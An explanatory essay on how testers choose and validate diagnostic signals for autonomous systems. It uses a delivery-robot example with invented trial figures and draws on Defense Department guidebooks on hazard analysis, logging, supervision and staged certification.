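The engineers calculate the two metres from the robot's motion. If it takes 0.3 seconds to react, it travels 0.45 metres before braking, then another 0.75 metres while braking at 1.5 m/s². Adding the half-metre margin gives 1.7 metres, which they round up to two.

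Testers can easily overlook the shared clock. If the scanner's clock and the robot's differ by half a second, the testers will get the moving robot's position wrong by 0.75 metres, which is more than the margin they are trying to verify.

The Department of Defense advises testers to break a large claim into smaller ones and look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim despite the evidence for it. For instance, the test course may have had only standing adults on it, while the pavements outside also have children and people in wheelchairs. Testers who think of this early can record each person's height and posture. Tate cites a software reliability standard that likewise calls for engineers to build the case as they make design decisions, rather than afterwards to justify them.

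Tate also asserts, without proof, that one case for dependability would take less work than separate cases for safety, security and reliability. He reasons that the same features of autonomous systems cause problems for all three. A single log of the object list could serve several purposes, but security testers may need records that safety testers would not think to ask for, such as who changed the software and when.

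Middleton says a good measure is relevant, specific, easily obtained, clear, precise, repeatable, standardised and traceable to a requirement. These qualities can conflict. Motor current is easy to obtain, precise and repeatable, yet it may be irrelevant to whether a robot detects a child. He adds that no historical measures exist for perception, reasoning or deciding, so testers have to develop their own.

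### Which wrong decisions matter

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis that treats safety as a problem of control. It covers accidents in which a person or a machine gives the wrong command although no part has broken. The Department of Defense describes four steps:

1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could cause them and the constraints that would avoid the hazards.
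2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives each command and what feedback comes back.
3. They ask how each command could be unsafe. It might be missing, it might come when it should not, it might come too early, too late or out of order, or it might last too long or end too soon.
4. They work out what could cause each unsafe command.

One hazard for the robot is standing in the path of a moving car. The next table applies the third and fourth steps to the robot's stop command at a road crossing, and adds a signal that could reveal each cause.

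| Unsafe command | Possible cause | Signal that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| No stop, although a car is coming | The software loses track of the car behind a parked van | A tracked object vanishes from the list |
| A stop in the middle of the road | The camera software reports an obstacle that is not there | The camera and laser scanner disagree |
| A stop that comes too late | The computer is overloaded | Time from image to command |
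| A stop that ends too soon | The robot and its remote supervisor each assume that the other is in control | A log of who has control |

This table omits motor current, which might reveal a jammed wheel. The last row concerns a misunderstanding between a person and a machine, which testers could miss if they examined only the robot.

The Department of Defense summarises a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas in which experts applied the method to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews, but the experts found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. For example, they found inadequate protection against flying outside safe limits and some ambiguous procedures for handing control between the software and a person.

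This is good evidence that the earlier reviews had left gaps. It is weaker evidence for the method itself, because another group of experts might have found many of the same issues with a different method, or just by looking again. The summary also omits how many of the 50 issues would have caused an accident. The Department of Defense warns that the quality of the results can vary widely with the analysts' skill, and that the method does not directly produce probabilities. Testers can therefore use the method to help decide what to record, but they need a trial to find out how often each problem occurs and whether the proposed signal detects it.

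Testers can check their list of candidate signals against the causes of poor performance that they may have to tell apart. The Department of Defense names five in its guidebook on AI-enabled systems: unrepresentative data, flawed decision algorithms, inaccurate information reaching those algorithms, poor integration of the AI into the larger system, and problems with the human interface that stem from a flawed plan for using it. If one of these causes would not show up in any signal on the list, the list has a gap. When people and machines work closely together, testers may also have to take measurements from the people, especially under stress or a heavy workload.

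### Scoring four signals on 1,000 deliveries

The robot company now makes 1,000 trial deliveries (all the numbers in this example are invented). Reviewers watch video from a separate camera and mark a run as failed if the robot hits something, blocks the pavement for over a minute or needs rescuing. They do not see the candidate signals, so an alarm cannot influence their verdict. They find 50 failed runs and 950 sound ones.

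The company tests four flags: unusually high motor current, low confidence from the object detector, disagreement between the camera and the laser scanner (lidar), and a tracked object that vanishes while it should still be in view. The low-confidence flag marks 120 runs, including 30 of the 50 failures, so its sensitivity is 60%. It also marks 90 of the 950 sound runs, a false-alarm rate of 9.5%. Its likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by false-alarm rate, is 6.3.

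| Signal | Runs flagged | Failures flagged | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High motor current | 60 | 5 | 10% | 5.8% | 1.7 |
| Low detector confidence | 120 | 30 | 60% | 9.5% | 6.3 |
| Camera–lidar disagreement | 90 | 28 | 56% | 6.5% | 8.6 |
| Vanishing tracked object | 75 | 15 | 30% | 6.3% | 4.8 |

If the company could keep only one signal, it would have to choose between low confidence, which catches the most failures, and disagreement, whose flags are the strongest evidence of a failure. If it chose low confidence and could add a second signal, disagreement would seem the obvious addition, since its sensitivity and likelihood ratio are both nearly twice those of the vanishing-object signal.

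Of the 28 failures that disagreement catches, 24 also have low confidence, perhaps because glare in the camera image causes both. Low confidence catches only three of the 15 vanishing-object failures. In the other 12, the detector may have been confident about a person until she walked behind a van.

| Signals used | Failures caught | Sensitivity | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 30 | 60% | 90 |
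| Confidence and disagreement | 34 | 68% | at most 152 |
| Confidence and vanishing objects | 42 | 84% | at most 150 |

The weaker signal is therefore the better addition. Confidence does not flag 20 of the failures and 860 of the sound runs. Among these runs, the vanishing-object signal flags 12 failures (60%) and at most 60 sound runs (7%), so its likelihood ratio is at least 8.6. Disagreement flags four of the failures (20%). If none of its false alarms overlap with those from confidence, it also flags 62 of the sound runs (7%), and its ratio drops to 2.8.

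The overlap in false alarms matters too. If most of the sound runs that disagreement flags already have low confidence, adding disagreement as a third signal would cause few new false alarms. But it would only raise the number of failures caught from 42 to at most 46.

Motor current might also be worth keeping if the five failures it caught are among the eight that confidence and vanishing objects both miss. That could happen if, for instance, those five began with a jammed wheel. However, flagging runs at random at the same rate would catch about three of the 50 failures, so catching five is weak evidence that motor current detects anything.

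Even the better results are uncertain. Low confidence caught 30 of 50 failures, so the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 46% to 72%. For the 20 failures it missed, the intervals are 39% to 78% for vanishing objects and 8% to 42% for disagreement. These overlap slightly, so the company should confirm its choice with new runs. Halving the width of such an interval would take about four times as many failures, which means 4,000 runs at the same failure rate. The company could create failures deliberately, as in mutation analysis, but a signal that detects artificial defects may miss natural ones.

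### Checking the choice on different runs

Testers who try many signals will find some that appear to predict failure by chance. A signal that is unrelated to failure and flags 6% of all runs has about a 3% chance of flagging at least seven of the 50 failures, which would give it a likelihood ratio above 2. Among 100 such signals, about three would have a ratio that high.

Testers can avoid this problem by settling on the signals and their thresholds, then scoring them on runs they did not use to choose them. Setting aside whole neighbourhoods, seasons or kinds of weather works better than setting aside a random fifth of the original runs. A random fifth is not enough, because many of its runs would come from the same streets and afternoons as the rest.

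The original 1,000 deliveries all took place in dry weather, so the company tests its two chosen signals on 400 deliveries in the rain, 40 of which fail.

| Signal in the rain | Failures flagged | Sound runs flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low detector confidence | 26 of 40 (65%) | 108 of 360 (30%) | 2.2 |
| Vanishing tracked object | 12 of 40 (30%) | 25 of 360 (7%) | 4.3 |

Rain lowers the detector's confidence even in runs without a failure, so a flag is much weaker evidence in the rain than in dry weather. Sensitivity alone doesn't reveal this, since it is slightly higher in the rain. The company could set a separate threshold for wet weather, but it would then need more rainy runs to check it.

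A software update can change these figures even when it improves the system. Suppose engineers investigate the 30 failures with low confidence and fix the causes of 25 of them. Low confidence flags only five of the 25 remaining failures, so its sensitivity has fallen from 60% to 20%. If its false-alarm rate has not changed, its likelihood ratio is now about 2. The company may need a different signal to find the remaining failures.

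As an easy first check, the company can replay stored recordings through the new software to see whether the detector's confidence scores have shifted. It also needs new deliveries, because a replay cannot show where the updated robot would have gone.

### Progress measures between decision and outcome

A robot that chooses a crowded street at the start of a trip might get stuck 20 minutes later, after hundreds of sensible manoeuvres. To help judge such decisions, testers can record intermediate outcome measures, which track progress before the trip ends, like the yards gained on each play in American football.

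Porter and colleagues also use football to show why testers should measure early decisions separately. A team has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards, and if it succeeds it gets four more. On third down with many yards left, the choice of play strongly affects whether the team keeps the ball. But the team may face that situation only because it tried risky passes on the first two downs. Testers who examined only the last decision before a failure could blame the wrong decision.

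For the robot, intermediate measures might include the time lost at each junction, the distance travelled towards the customer and the closest approach to a pedestrian. A military test could use several measures for each stage of attacking a target. Porter and colleagues list these stages as detecting, identifying, tracking, locating, engaging and destroying the target.

Porter and colleagues prefer continuous quantities to yes-or-no results because they are more sensitive. Suppose an update cuts the robot's failure rate by a fifth, from 5% to 4%. The company would need about 6,700 runs with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual level of statistical significance. If the update instead cuts the average delay at junctions by a fifth, from 60 seconds to 48, and the delay has a standard deviation of 30 seconds, about 100 runs with each version are enough.

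The saving is worthwhile only if the intermediate measure is related to the outcome that matters. A football team can gain more yards than its opponent and still lose. The robot could reduce its delay by crossing through smaller gaps in traffic, which would improve the measure but increase the danger. Testers should therefore check how well an intermediate measure predicts failures, as they would for an alarm.

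In 2020, Porter and colleagues knew of no concerted effort in the Department of Defense to create such measures. They recommended starting with a standard process for developing them, since individual programmes might lack the necessary expertise or produce measures that nobody else could use. They based this advice on their professional judgement about how programmes behave, not on an experiment.

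### Getting access to the data

Testers may not be able to tell how software works, even when its developers can. According to Porter and colleagues, this had already happened with several military systems because companies wanted to protect proprietary information. The Department of Defense warns that vendors may refuse to share important data with government testers, or use their own labels and formats without explaining them clearly.

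Testers have to settle their list of signals before the buyer signs the contract. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems says that expanded diagnostic data, including data from the decision-making algorithms, will be available only if the contract provides for them. It suggests that testers estimate how much time and money the data would save, and that buyers could invite bids with different levels of data sharing. For example, if access to a robot's object list cost $400,000 but made 300 live runs at $2,000 each unnecessary, it would save $200,000. The guidebook says these estimates depend heavily on the system and gives no general figure.

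### Recording, storage and interference

Porter and colleagues want nearly all autonomous systems to have built-in instruments for recording data, along with the means to transmit, organise and store it. At a minimum, these record what the system received as input and what it did. Human observers cannot record this accurately enough, because two situations they would both describe as "busy street, light rain" may give the software very different inputs. The software's behaviour would then look random in their notes.

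Early in testing, nobody knows which internal variables matter, so testers may have to record all of them. Porter and colleagues propose recording fewer variables as testers learn which ones matter, while keeping the ability to add more after an accident or an update.

Recording every signal can take a lot of storage. If the robot's cameras and laser scanner produce 30 megabytes per second, a half-hour delivery fills 54 gigabytes, and 1,000 deliveries fill 54 terabytes. The object list and planned route might need only 0.05 megabytes per second, or 90 gigabytes for all 1,000 deliveries. But without the raw images, testers could not work out why the detector missed someone.

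Testers who keep raw data only from flagged runs lose the data on the failures that matter most, the ones their signals missed. In the delivery trial, the two chosen signals missed eight of the 50 failures. If the company had kept only flagged runs, its records would contain the other 42 failures, and the signals' sensitivity would appear to be 100%. Keeping a random tenth of the unflagged runs would preserve, on average, less than one of the eight missed failures. The company therefore also needs evidence from outside the robot, such as complaints and rescue calls, and has to keep the raw data long enough for these to arrive.

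Logs also need protection. Porter and colleagues warn that an enemy might partly reconstruct how the system works by reading the logs, or corrupt later training or evaluation by altering them.

Instruments can change the behaviour they record. The Department of Defense notes that observing software as it runs usually slows it somewhat. If logging delays the robot's braking by 0.2 seconds, the robot travels an extra 0.3 metres, more than half the margin in the original claim. Testers can measure this effect by repeating some runs with the recorder off and using only external instruments.

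Removing the recorder after the trial creates a different problem, because the company then sells a slightly different robot from the one it tested. The Department of Defense says that keeping diagnostic instruments throughout a system's life can be very valuable, but that testers have to weigh this against the space, weight, power, processing and cooling the instruments need. These demands matter more on a small drone than on a ship.

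### When no signal is good enough

Testers should decide what counts as good enough before they see the results. Suppose the robot company requires its signals to catch at least 80% of failures while flagging no more than 20% of sound runs. In dry weather, confidence and vanishing objects together meet both conditions. In rain, they fail the second condition because confidence alone flags 30% of sound runs.

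The simplest response is to operate the robot only in dry weather. An assurance case always applies to a particular range of operating conditions, and Tate gives limits on location and weather as examples. The restriction itself needs a signal, because the robot or its operator has to recognise rain and have a safe plan for when it starts during a delivery.

The company could also keep a person in charge of decisions that testers cannot check with the signals. This suits a robot that can wait at the kerb until a remote supervisor approves the crossing. Porter and colleagues caution that supervision works only for tasks that a person can meaningfully oversee, which rules out decisions made too fast for a person to oversee. The company would have to test whether supervisors stay attentive after approving hundreds of safe crossings. Where the danger is that the robot exceeds a physical limit,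 runtime assurance may protect it without anyone judging its decisions.

The company can also give the robot more freedom in stages. Porter and colleagues base this approach on the training of hospital doctors, who start with less risky tasks under supervision and gain independence as they show competence. They propose it for systems that are too dangerous to test freely and too hard to simulate convincingly, such as a robot neurosurgeon.

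In one military example, an autonomous fighter aircraft first gets approval only for reconnaissance. On these missions, it also records what it would have done with capabilities it is not yet allowed to use, such as electronic attack. Evaluators review these "shadow" decisions. If the decisions are good enough, the aircraft may carry out electronic attacks, but at first a person must approve each one.

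Shadow decisions are made in real conditions and carry little risk. But as with tests on recorded data, testers cannot see how the enemy would react, because the aircraft does not carry out the attack. A long record of good shadow decisions is therefore a reason to begin supervised trials of the new capability, but it cannot replace them.

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook includes a similar approach, task-based certification, in which testers certify a system only for tasks in which it has proved trustworthy. The guidebook says this can speed up development and reduce costs, but it reports no measurements of either. It also acknowledges that judging complex decisions can be subjective.

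### Military guidebooks and civilian practice

Much of the method in the 2025 guidebooks comes from outside the military. The Department of Defense recommends AMLAS, a framework for building assurance cases for autonomous systems with machine-learning components, and refers readers to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for guidance on hazard analysis. The department's sample diagram of an assurance case comes from *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*.

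The practical differences between military and company testers are larger. A military tester usually examines a system that another organisation built, so the guidebooks discuss contracts at length. A company such as Waymo can record whatever it likes from its own cars, while outsiders depend on what the company chooses or has to publish.

Civilian regulators sometimes prescribe the signals. California's new rules require companies to report hard braking, system failures and vehicles that get stuck. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems states that it is not a directive, and leaves each programme to choose its own measures. That flexibility suits systems as different as submarines and aircraft. A fixed list makes results easier to compare and is easier to enforce, but it can omit the signal that matters for a particular design.

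Civilian operators can also check a signal against real outcomes more often than military testers can. A large robotaxi fleet drives millions of ordinary miles in the conditions its developers designed it for. Military systems may have to work in a war that has not happened, and the Department of Defense notes that enemies conceal data about their plans and tactics. Military testers therefore must rely more on simulation and on understanding why a system acts as it does.

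Both sides have more evidence about individual signals than about how to choose them. Experiments have measured how well vibration detects damaged gears and how well image-based monitors predict crashes in a simulator. By contrast, the advice to work back from an assurance case is based on reasoning, and the advice to analyse hazards first is based on case studies such as the one with the uncrewed aircraft. A stronger test would give two teams the same robot with the same hidden defects, let only one of them use hazard analysis to choose its signals, and compare how many defects each found.
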